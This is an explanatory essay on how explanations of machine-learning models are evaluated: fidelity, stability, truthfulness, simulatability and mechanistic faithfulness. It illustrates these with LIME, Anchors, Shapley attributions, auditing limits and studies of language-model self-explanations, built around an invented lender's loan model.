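# Must an explanation be faithful to a model's mechanism? Predictive accuracy, stability and truthfulness as criteria for explanations

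## What is an explanation of a model, and what can it be faithful to?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that tries to give people understandable accounts of what automated systems do. The system is usually a *model* in the machine-learning sense, which turns an input, such as the details of a loan application, into an output, such as "approve" or "refuse". Mathematically, a model is a function f whose output for an input x is f(x). A modern neural network computes f using millions of learned numbers or more, and listing them would not help a refused applicant understand the decision. An *explanation* is information about the model that a person can use instead. It may concern a single output or the model's behaviour in general.

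People want explanations because a good score on test data leaves out much of what they care about. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risks. These patients did die less often in the data, but only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have cut back the care that was keeping them alive. An account of what the predictions depend on might reveal this problem, which the model's accuracy would not.

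The running example is an invented lender whose model subtracts an applicant's debt from their income, both in thousands, to get a margin. The model approves the loan if the margin is at least 20, except in postcode zone Z, where the margin must be at least 30. The lender gives applicants a shorter explanation, "approved if the margin is at least 20". Suppose 1,000 people apply, 100 of them live in zone Z, and 40 of those 100 have a margin of at least 20 but below 30. The short explanation wrongly predicts approval for these 40 people and matches the model's decision for everyone else. It is therefore right for 960 of the 1,000 applicants, and for 60 of the 100 in zone Z.

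### Surrogates, attributions, counterfactuals and self-explanations

The lender's short rule serves as a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the original to help people understand it. Researchers normally fit surrogates automatically. The textbook chapter *Properties of Explanations* gives the example of a support vector machine that predicts cancer risk. Few people can read the formula of this type of classifier. A decision tree fitted to the classifier's outputs replaces the formula with a short series of yes-or-no questions.

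A *feature attribution* scores each input feature for its influence on the output. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give the example of a model that predicts that a patient has flu. The attribution lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare this list with medical knowledge about flu.

A *counterfactual* is an altered version of the input, used to find out what the model would have done. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) also uses the example of a loan. A lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough. The method is to change one or a few variables, hold the rest constant and report the new output, ideally for the smallest change that alters it. More than one such change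 can reverse the same decision. Take an applicant in zone Z with an income of 55 and a debt of 30. The margin is 25, so the lender's model refuses. It would have approved the same person with a debt of 25, or with the same debt and an address outside the zone.

Language models have introduced a fourth kind of explanation, the *self-explanation*, in which the model says in ordinary text why it gave an answer. The same network produces both the answer and the explanation, whereas the other three kinds come from procedures that people design to examine the model from outside. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give language models short patient descriptions and have them predict heart disease and explain the prediction. If the answer flips when only the patient's age changes, the explanation should mention age.

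### How LIME builds a surrogate

The best-known procedure for building a surrogate is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from Ribeiro and colleagues' paper. "Model-agnostic" means that it works on any model, because it uses only inputs and outputs. Nine years later, in *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) still counted it among the most prominent methods of its type, but listed fidelity and stability among its known problems.

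Suppose a classifier sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism", and someone wants to know why it labeled one post, x, "atheism". LIME first represents the post as a row of ones, one for each distinct word, so that a zero can mark a missing word. It then follows five steps.

1. **Sample.** It makes many altered copies of the post by removing words at random. Each copy z has its own row of ones and zeros, z′.
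2. **Query.** It runs the classifier on every copy and records f(z), the probability of "atheism".
3. **Weight.** It gives each copy a weight that falls with its distance D from the original post: π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of about 0.37 and a copy twice as far away about 0.02, so distant copies hardly count.
4. **Fit.** It looks for a linear model g that gives every word a number and adds up the numbers of the words present. The misfit is the weighted sum of squared errors, L = Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))².
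5. **Keep it short.** It picks the g that minimises L + Ω(g), where Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text, the penalty is zero up to a chosen number of words, K, and infinite beyond it. Solving this exactly takes too long, so LIME first selects K words by a standard shortcut and then computes their numbers.

The output is a list of K words with a number beside each, so it is a feature attribution taken from a surrogate model. In the newsgroup case, the classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but its decision depended on words including "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The classifier had learned an accidental pattern in how the posts were formatted.

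Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge three limits of LIME. The surrogate matches the model near the chosen case but may not match it elsewhere. If the model's output curves sharply even close to the case, no linear surrogate will fit. Some behaviour also can't be expressed in the explanation's vocabulary. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to a tint across the whole picture, which a list of present or absent image patches can't describe. In addition, because LIME uses only a model's outputs, two models with the same outputs on the sampled copies get the same explanation, however differently they compute those outputs.

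### Outputs, process and world

An explanation can therefore describe at least two things about a model: which outputs go with which inputs, and how the model gets from input to output. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) calls a match with the outputs behavioural faithfulness and a match with the internal steps explanatory faithfulness. It takes the distinction from *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which makes explanatory faithfulness measurable. A network passes its input through a series of layers, and the activations at a layer are the numbers that represent the network's internal state at that point. An explanation that sets out an algorithm is explanatorily faithful, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that the algorithm's intermediate values match the network's activations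 at each layer.

Two systems can produce the same outputs by different methods, just as different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list. Olah (2025) uses this comparison in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* and then builds a small example. The original network turns each number it receives into its absolute value. Olah trained a transcoder on it, a simplified replacement for a network layer that learns to reproduce the layer's output with as few active parts as possible. On ordinary data, the transcoder recovered the original method. When a single data point made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder also developed a part, absent from the original, that detected that point and produced its answer directly. The note is informal and covers only a toy model, but it shows that a replacement can reproduce the outputs by a different method. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are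 incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in another toy model, where the replacement turned chains of several steps into sums of single steps.

An explanation can also be faithful to a third thing, the world that the training data came from. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) shows how easily an explanation can come to describe that world. The paper studies attributions based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. In a model, the features are the players. They join one at a time, and each is credited with the average change in the model's expected output when its value becomes known. This expected output can be calculated in two ways. One breaks the statistical ties between known and unknown features. For a linear model, feature i then gets a credit of βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its coefficient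 times the difference between its value and the average, so a feature with a coefficient of zero gets no credit. The other lets known features carry information about unknown ones, as they do in the data.

Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index. They compared two methods of assigning credit to features. The first gave body mass index no credit. The second gave it some because it is correlated with features the model uses, which is wrong as a description of the model. Chen and colleagues defend both methods, for different purposes. The first suits a refused loan applicant, who needs to know about the lender's model. On real loan data, changing the features it ranked highest cut the predicted risk of default far more than changing those the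 second ranked highest. The second suits a biologist who wants to learn about genes. In a simulated drug study where 40 of 1,000 genes drove the response, it found more of the 40 than the first did.

An explanation can be faithful to a model without being true of the phenomenon the model predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this is so even if the model is perfectly accurate and the explanation perfectly faithful. Accuracy compares the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither tests whether the model works the way the phenomenon does, so a scientist needs outside theory or experiments to find out. For example, a complete account of the lender's rule, including zone Z, would not show whether people in zone Z are worse at repaying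 loans.

### Faithful or merely convincing

Readers usually ask first whether an explanation makes sense to them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes this from faithfulness, and most later work follows the distinction. In the paper's usage, *plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, but nothing in that training ties them to the model being explained. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason, and who takes the reason for the model's own. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful reason may be the worst possible case.

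An explanation can also look wrong and still be faithful to the model. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) describes a medical image classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by patient information in the background of the picture. An explanation that highlights the background looks absurd next to an outline of the tumour, but it correctly shows what the classifier uses. A doctor who rejected it would go on trusting a bad classifier. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, points out that someone looking at an odd heat map cannot tell whether the explanation method or the model has gone wrong.

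For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of any measurement of faithfulness. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to improve users' performance. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and would make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with how the model decided.

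They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation shorter than the model loses information, so it will diverge from the model on some input, and a critic who looks long enough will find that input. They want to judge faithfulness by degree, for a particular model, task or region of inputs.

### One word, several meanings

"Faithful" has no settled meaning in research on explanations. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. Part of the reason is that researchers can't observe a model's reasoning process directly, so they measure something related and call it faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two assumptions behind such substitutions. The first is that models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. Under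 this assumption, a surrogate model with different predictions is unfaithful, so researchers test whether the outputs agree. The second is that similar decisions on similar inputs must come from similar reasoning. An explanation that changes sharply between such inputs is then unfaithful, so researchers test for stability. Jacovi and Goldberg don't endorse either assumption, and the sorting algorithms are a counterexample to the first.

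The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) accepts the second test and treats importance scores that stay steady under small changes to the input as a sign of faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use the term to mean that an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for one input. They prove that three common measures of faithfulness in this sense can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

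| Source | What "faithful" means there | Word used from here on |
|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | The surrogate's outputs match the model's near the case | Fidelity (local) |
| Mayne and colleagues | Observers predict the model better with the explanation than without it | Simulatability |
| *Towards Transparent AI* (one of its measures) | Importance scores hold steady under small changes of input | Stability |
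| Shanklin and colleagues | The account of the model's behaviour for one input is accurate | Truthfulness (about behaviour) |
| Jacovi and Goldberg | The explanation reflects the true reasoning process | Mechanistic faithfulness |

*Fidelity* is the share of inputs in a stated set on which the explanation's predictions match the model's outputs, or g(x) = f(x) for a surrogate g and a model f. The lender's short explanation has a fidelity of 0.96 over all applicants and 0.60 over zone Z, so a fidelity figure means little without the set it was measured on. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares predictions with the world. A surrogate with perfect fidelity repeats the model's mistakes. *Simulatability* is how well a person, or another model in their place, can predict the model's outputs on other inputs after reading the explanation.

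*Stability* means that similar cases that the model treats alike receive similar explanations. Suppose two neighbours with margins of 35 and 36 both get their loans. If one letter gives income as the reason for approval and the other gives postcode, the explanations are unstable. LIME can cause this instability by itself, because each run draws a new random sample.

An explanation is *truthful* when its statements, and what a reader will naturally infer from them, are true of the model. Some such statements can be tested by running the model, and *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) builds its method on claims of that kind. Even a literally correct explanation can mislead through what readers infer from it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines systems in which one component highlights words in a text and another decides from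 the highlighted words alone. The highlight correctly marks everything the second component received. But the first component could settle the verdict itself and pass it on in code, say by highlighting the start of the text for "positive" and the end for "negative", while the reader assumes that the meaning of the words counted. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the highlights, and it recovered one system's verdicts on film reviews 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This shows that nothing in the system's design prevents such a code, but it does not prove that the system uses one. Philosophers of science disagree about whether an explanation can contain some falsehood and still give understanding.

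*Mechanistic faithfulness*, the most demanding of these properties, requires an explanation to describe the steps or internal states by which the model reached its output. A false description of the steps is also untruthful, but an explanation can be truthful without describing them. Counterfactuals leave the steps out by design, which Wachter and colleagues consider an advantage. They report how the output depends on facts about the applicant. For example, "With a debt of 25 you would have got the loan" is true for the applicant in zone Z, but it doesn't mention margins or thresholds.

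## How often must an explanation predict the model's output correctly?

An explanation that leaves out the model's steps can still predict its outputs. For a surrogate g, a model f and a stated set of n inputs x₁ to xₙ,

fidelity = (1/n) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)],

where 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. If both return probabilities, they will almost never agree exactly. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, therefore averages the squared difference between them, so that a lower figure means a closer match.

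The formula only works for explanations that make a prediction. Subhash and colleagues point out that a surrogate makes predictions by itself, but a list of feature scores doesn't. A common workaround is to keep the features that the explanation selects, reset the others to a baseline value and see what the model then predicts.

The strictest requirement is 100% fidelity on every input. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts surrogates that must equal the model throughout a domain with surrogates that only have to do well on a finite set of points, and mentions options in between. At the lender, no rule that ignores zone Z could meet the strict requirement. Anyone who accepts a shorter explanation has to decide how much disagreement with the model to allow, and on which inputs.

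### Treating the explanation as a separate system

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, suggest that regulators could set such a requirement. They start from the explanations American law requires of human decision-makers. These usually concern which factors mattered, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases ended differently. All three are about how inputs affect outcomes. The researchers argue that explaining this doesn't require tracing bits through a machine, just as a human explanation doesn't require tracing signals through neurons, and that people couldn't interpret either. An investigator can find out whether race affected a loan decision by resubmitting the application with only the race changed, without the lender revealing how its model works.

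They therefore treat the explanation system as separate from the AI system. The AI system takes an input x and returns a prediction ŷ. The explanation system supplies a readable rule for that case, which takes the same input and returns its own prediction ỹ. A tester checks whether ỹ equals ŷ for the original x, then again after small changes to x. The second check is there because people act on explanations. For example, an applicant who is told that low income led to a rejection will expect a higher income to bring approval.

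A tester can count how often an explanation predicts the model's output correctly, so regulation could require correct predictions in some proportion of cases, or only in certain contexts. Doshi-Velez and colleagues don't propose a figure, but they see an advantage in this flexibility because a system could use much more complex logic for the few cases that need it.

The comparison with neurons shows that people can hold one another to account without knowing the mechanism behind their decisions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend holding AI systems to the same standard for now, but expect that this may change. They note that people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterwards, whereas engineers can design an AI system to store its inputs and intermediate steps exactly.

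### How the use sets the threshold

A scientist looking for promising proteins can discard a few wrong suggestions, but a loan applicant who acts on one may lose money. Subhash and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to show that explanations need different properties for different uses. Burger also concludes that no universal threshold exists, because acceptable error depends on the application and its consequences.

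A simple calculation shows how the consequences can set the threshold. Suppose a correct prediction is worth B to the person who relies on it, a wrong one costs C, and ignoring the explanation brings neither gain nor loss. If the explanation is right with probability p, relying on it is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average. This is at least zero when

p ≥ C/(B + C).

If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good (C = B), the threshold is 50%. It rises to 90% if C = 9B and to 99% if C = 99B. Doing without the explanation sometimes has its own value, V, perhaps because the applicant can phone the lender and ask. The threshold then rises to (C + V)/(B + C).

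The p in this formula is the chance that the explanation is right in the person's actual situation, which may differ from its overall fidelity. Suppose that 600 of the lender's 1,000 applicants have a margin of at least 20, and that 50 of these 600 live in zone Z. The short explanation predicts approval for all 600 and is right for 560 of them, or 93%. It predicts refusal for the other 400 and is right every time. Someone about to put down a deposit on a house because the explanation predicts approval should use the 93%, not the overall 96%. In a related breakdown, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, report how often a surrogate agrees with the model separately for inputs the model accepts and inputs it rejects.

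### The average and zone Z

With C = 9B, both 96% and 93% pass the 90% threshold, but the 60% in zone Z falls far short. The explanation predicts approval for 50 residents there and is wrong about 40 of them. A regulator who asked for 95% overall would still accept the explanation, because overall fidelity is an average weighted by the size of each group: 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 60% = 96%. The flexibility that Doshi-Velez and colleagues welcome can leave all of the errors with one group.

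Such gaps also occur with real data. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured the fidelity of several explanation methods on four popular datasets. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between subgroups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% lower than the average. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses two measures from that work. One is the largest gap between any group's fidelity and the average, which is 36 percentage points for the lender. The other is the average difference between groups, which is 40 points when the only groups are zone Z and everywhere else. Both measures require the tester to choose the groups beforehand, so a tester who compared only men and women might miss zone Z.

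Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, avoid the average in a different way. They point out that an average can be the same whether a few people get terrible explanations or many get mediocre ones. They treat each person's explanation as a simple rule for a region around that person's case, and measure how often the rule disagrees with the model there. The user sets a limit, γ, on this error, and the explainer's score is the share of people whose explanations reach or exceed it. For example, a regulator could set γ at 10% and allow at most 1% of explanations to reach or exceed it.

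### Scoring well by always giving the same answer

Suppose a second lender refuses 95% of its applicants. The explanation "always refused" has a fidelity of 95%, although it uses no information about the applicants and is wrong about everyone who gets a loan. A high score may therefore reflect only how common one output is.

Weather forecasters face the same problem and compare each forecast with a simple reference. Burger applies their remedy to surrogates:

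skill = 1 − (disagreement of the surrogate with the model) / (disagreement of the reference with the model).

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative skill means the reference does better. At the second lender, the reference "always refused" is wrong 5% of the time, so a rule that is right 96% of the time has a skill of 1 − 0.04/0.05 = 0.2. The first lender approves 560 of its 1,000 applicants, so the best constant answer, "always approved", is wrong 44% of the time, and a rule with the same 96% accuracy has a skill of 1 − 0.04/0.44 = 0.91. In zone Z, however, the first lender refuses 90 of 100 applicants. "Always refused" is right for 90 of them and the short explanation is right for 60, so the explanation has a skill of 1 − 0.40/0.10 = −3.

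Burger found that skill can also vary with distance from the case. The experiment used artificial data with two features and explained a small neural network at 50 points close to its decision boundary, where its output changes from one class to the other. For each point, Burger fitted a simple surrogate to random samples from the surrounding area and tested it on new ones. Across the whole area, the mean squared difference was 0.0536 and the skill, relative to a constant prediction, was 0.742. Close to the point, the difference was 0.1094 and the skill was 0.258. Only 4.3% of the test samples fell that close, so the samples most like the case had little effect on the overall score.

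### Anchors

LIME's explanations don't show which other inputs they apply to. In a review containing "not bad", LIME may show "not" as a positive word, and a reader could wrongly carry this over to "not good". *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposes explanations with a stated scope. An anchor is an if-then rule, such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts positive", and this rule doesn't apply to reviews that lack either word.

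The method draws sample inputs z from a distribution D, which for tables of data comes from real records. A rule A for the case x then has two scores:

precision(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), among samples that satisfy A

coverage(A) = the probability that a sample satisfies A

The aim is to find the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision is at least a chosen threshold τ. Precision usually can't be computed exactly, so the method estimates it from samples and requires a probability of at least 1 − δ that the rule's precision is at least τ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05.

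Take an applicant outside zone Z with a margin of 35, and let D be the lender's pool of applicants. The search starts with an empty rule, "always approved", which has a precision of 56%, and then tries adding one condition at a time. It uses most of its queries on the candidates that are hardest to separate, keeps the best few (ten in the paper) and extends those. "Margin at least 20" fails because its precision is only 93%. "Margin at least 20 and outside zone Z" has a precision of 100% and covers 550 of the 1,000 applicants. "Margin at least 30" also has a precision of 100%, but the search chooses the longer rule if it covers more applicants.

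The threshold matters here too, because with τ at 0.9 the rule "margin at least 20" would pass, and would be preferred for its greater coverage of 60%. An approved applicant in zone Z could then receive it as an explanation, although it is wrong for four-fifths of the zone Z residents it covers.

In tests on three datasets with three types of model, anchors had an average precision of 93.4% to 99.7% on new cases. LIME's explanations averaged 65.7% to 81.0% when a simulated user applied them to every case. Two of the nine averages for anchors were slightly below 95%, which can happen because the guarantee applies to samples from D and holds only with high probability. Coverage was often small. It reached 28.6% for a model of loan defaults, where one anchor predicted a bad loan for any credit score of 649 or less. For a neural network that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested,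 it was only 1.1%. These figures do not measure whether real readers apply anchors correctly.

Higher precision normally reduces coverage. When *ReasonX* (2026) raised the minimum confidence required of anchors, the rules became less general. At the extreme, a rule that lists every detail of the case is always a valid anchor but applies to almost nobody else. Ribeiro and colleagues show a case near the decision boundary whose anchor needed nine conditions, including country, race, age and occupation. A reader could learn little from it except that the case was close to the boundary.

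### Choosing the inputs

LIME and Anchors test the model on altered inputs that may not resemble real ones. Burger added random noise to census records and found that about 73% of the results were impossible, mostly because they contained negative capital gains or losses. Most people have zeros in both columns, and noise makes each zero negative half the time, so at least one value is negative in three cases out of four. Preserving the correlations between columns didn't help, but resampling real records avoided the problem completely. A surrogate could therefore match the model well on impossible records but poorly on real ones.

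But real records aren't always the right choice. An applicant may ask what would happen at another address, and the lender's files may not contain such a case. Burger therefore recommends deciding on the intended inputs before scoring anything.

Someone must also choose the size of the neighbourhood, since "small changes" could mean many things. Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted surrogates within circles of different sizes around one input. Smaller circles generally allowed higher fidelity, or a simpler surrogate for the same fidelity, but the explanation then applied to fewer cases. In one example, the weight on a feature was positive for a wide circle and negative for narrower ones, so a reader would have drawn opposite conclusions about that feature depending on the circle's size, which explanations seldom mention.

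### How many cases a test needs

Fidelity measured on a sample is an estimate. If the true value is p and a tester draws n cases at random, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of p. This margin is about 1.2 percentage points for a fidelity of 96% and 1,000 applicants, and about 10 points for a fidelity of 60% and 100 residents of zone Z. A sample of 100 applicants from all zones would include only about 10 residents of zone Z, and their margin of about 31 points would be too wide to distinguish 60% from 90%. Strict thresholds also need large samples. To show with 95% confidence that fidelity is at least 90%, a tester needs 29 correct predictions in a row, and to show that it is at least 99%, 299.

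An auditor who can't query the model may need much more data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider a group of users or a campaigning organisation that can see only the decisions and explanations people have received. To check one person's explanation, the group needs other people whose cases fall in the region that the explanation covers. The data required is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population in the smallest region, which can be tiny when there are many features. In one artificial example with d features, any linear explanation of certain points is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, which is less than one person in a billion when d is 20.

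*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) further supports this negative result. It proves exactly when someone can estimate the average output in every neighbourhood from a random sample, as checking the precision of anchors involves. Many small, separate neighbourhoods with mixed outputs require a large sample, even if the auditor already knows the model's output for every input, because the averages also depend on how common each type of case is.

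A regulator with unlimited queries can create test cases inside the region instead of waiting for suitable applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model than individual decisions and their explanations provide.

### What a guarantee covers

Some recent methods let the user choose the level of fidelity. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) describes a method that uses a feature attribution to keep only the most important parts of an image, so that the classifier still gives the same answer when the rest is blank. The method uses calibration images to find a cut-off score that works for a chosen share of them, such as 95%. The paper proves that, at that setting, the chance of leaving out something essential is at most 5% if new images come from the same source. In the paper's experiments, methods that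 kept whole patches of the image came closer to the chosen level than methods that picked single pixels. Higher confidence required larger explanations. The guarantee is an average over all images from the source, so it could still fail far more often for one kind of image, just as the lender's 96% does for zone Z.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs that the prediction alone left possible. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, an anchor with a precision below 100% isn't informative, because a deep enough tree can reverse the output in a tiny region around any applicant with almost no effect on precision. Anchors become informative if their precision is exactly 100%, or if the reader knows that the tree is shallow. This standard is demanding because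 it depends on what is possible, not on what is likely. An anchor with 95% precision is still likely to be right about someone drawn at random from the people it covers, but it can't assure a particular person that they aren't among the other 5%.

An explanation that predicts every output in the test set may still fail on other inputs. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that two models can behave identically on all the data used to certify them and very differently afterwards. They add a feature that is always zero in the certification data. One model gives this feature no weight and the other gives it a large weight, so their outputs differ only when the feature is nonzero. The same problem would arise if the lender tested its short explanation only on the 900 applicants outside zone Z. The explanation would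 score 100% whether or not the model had a special rule for the zone, and no statistic computed from those 900 decisions could show whether the rule exists.

Shakhovska and colleagues infer that certifying a model against such failures requires access to its structure, such as its weights. Their proof shows that these pairs of models exist, not that they are common, and it applies to tests on sampled data. Someone who can choose the inputs, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose, could change an applicant's postcode to zone Z and discover the rule without seeing any weights. They would have to think of trying it, which is easy for a loan form with only a few fields but much harder if the trigger could be any pattern of pixels in an image.

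## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Fidelity measures how well the predictions from an explanation match the model's outputs. But many explanations don't give predictions, so readers have to work them out themselves, and even a good rule doesn't help someone who misapplies it. Simulatability therefore measures how well readers predict the model's outputs.

Readers may be able to predict a model's output without an explanation. Anyone would guess, for example, that a lender's model approves an applicant with a huge income and no debt. Researchers therefore usually run the test in two rounds. In the first, the reader sees an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and predicts the output for the altered version. In the second, the reader predicts again after seeing an explanation of the original output. Researchers score both predictions against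 the model's actual output for the altered input and take the difference between the rounds. The test works for any type of explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, uses it to compare feature attributions put into words with reasons that language models write themselves.

### Early tests with people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first tests that isolated the effect of explanations in this way. Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of neural networks that labelled film reviews positive or negative, or used census records to predict whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. The tests covered five kinds of explanation: LIME, anchors, a similar known case (a "prototype"), a series of edits that reverses the output, and a combination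 of all four.

In one version of the test, which used no altered inputs, participants studied 16 examples of the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted again. The explained cases must be separate from the test cases because an explanation can reveal the model's output. LIME, for example, displays an estimate of that output for the case it explains. Hase and Bansal also chose cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, which kept participants from scoring well by giving the true answer. Participants had to make a prediction for every case, because otherwise an explanation that covers only a few easy cases would look better than it is.

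Only two results were clear. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 8.8 points. The prototypes raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points, with a margin of 8.6. Even these results need some caution, because Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, and about one in 20 would pass their test of significance by chance if no explanation had any effect.

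An explanation can fail to help a reader predict what a model will do without being wrong. In one example, the model rated a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and the anchor gave that word as the condition for a positive rating. The altered review used "teary" instead, so the anchor no longer applied and didn't help the reader predict the new rating, which was negative.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The combined explanations had some of the highest ratings, but they raised participants' accuracy on the census records by only 0.3 points. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the chance of a correct prediction. This range doesn't rule out a link, but it gives no reason to replace the prediction test with ratings. How plausible readers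 find an explanation may have little to do with how well it helps them predict what the model will do.

### Altered questions for language models

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) adapted the idea to self-explanations. A person who sees an input, a language model's answer and its explanation forms a mental model of how the language model behaves. They use it to predict the answers to other inputs, or make no prediction if they can't tell. A good explanation should be precise, so that the predictions match the real answers, and general, so that it applies to other inputs as well. Precision and coverage play similar roles for anchors, but with self-explanations the person decides which inputs the explanation covers.

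In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will then expect it to answer "yes" for penguins. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader, even though the model's answer about eagles was correct.

Mayne and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this earlier work. It scored only predictions made with the explanation, so it couldn't show how much the explanation had contributed to them. Some of its altered questions also depended on facts that weren't in the explanation. For example, one model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea was that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The altered question asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a reader has to know what weight the model would give for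 a dollar bill, which is irrelevant to the original question.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

Mayne and colleagues wanted a test that would stay useful as models improve, unlike tests that plant a misleading clue in the prompt and work only if the model follows it. They asked 18 language models to answer two-choice questions and explain their answers. Six of the seven datasets contained records about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing and employees who might leave their jobs. The seventh, Moral Machines, consisted of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups.

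For the six datasets of records, the altered input was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. This avoids impossible combinations, such as an age that contradicts a patient's menopausal status. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions. Five language models, in some cases the same ones being explained, acted as the readers in place of people. They predicted each answer without the explanation and then with it.

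If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without explanations and A₁ their accuracy with them, the simulatability gain is A₁ − A₀. This gain is necessarily small when A₀ is already high, so Mayne and colleagues divide it by the room left for improvement:

normalized simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

Suppose someone predicts the lender's decisions on 20 altered applications and gets 12 right without the short explanation and 18 right with it. Accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.9, a gain of 0.3. The normalized gain is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, because the explanation removed six of the eight errors. This is the same calculation as Burger's skill score, with accuracy without the explanation as the reference.

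The result depends on which alterations are used. If all 20 move an applicant with a margin of 25 into zone Z, a reader who trusts the short explanation will predict approval every time and get all 20 wrong. If the same reader got 12 of the 20 right without the explanation, the normalized gain is (0 − 0.6)/0.4 = −1.5.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models in January 2026. Self-explanations raised predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (a normalized gain of 11.0% to 36.5%). The table shows six of the models. Its last column shows how often all five predictors were wrong when given the explanation.

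| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
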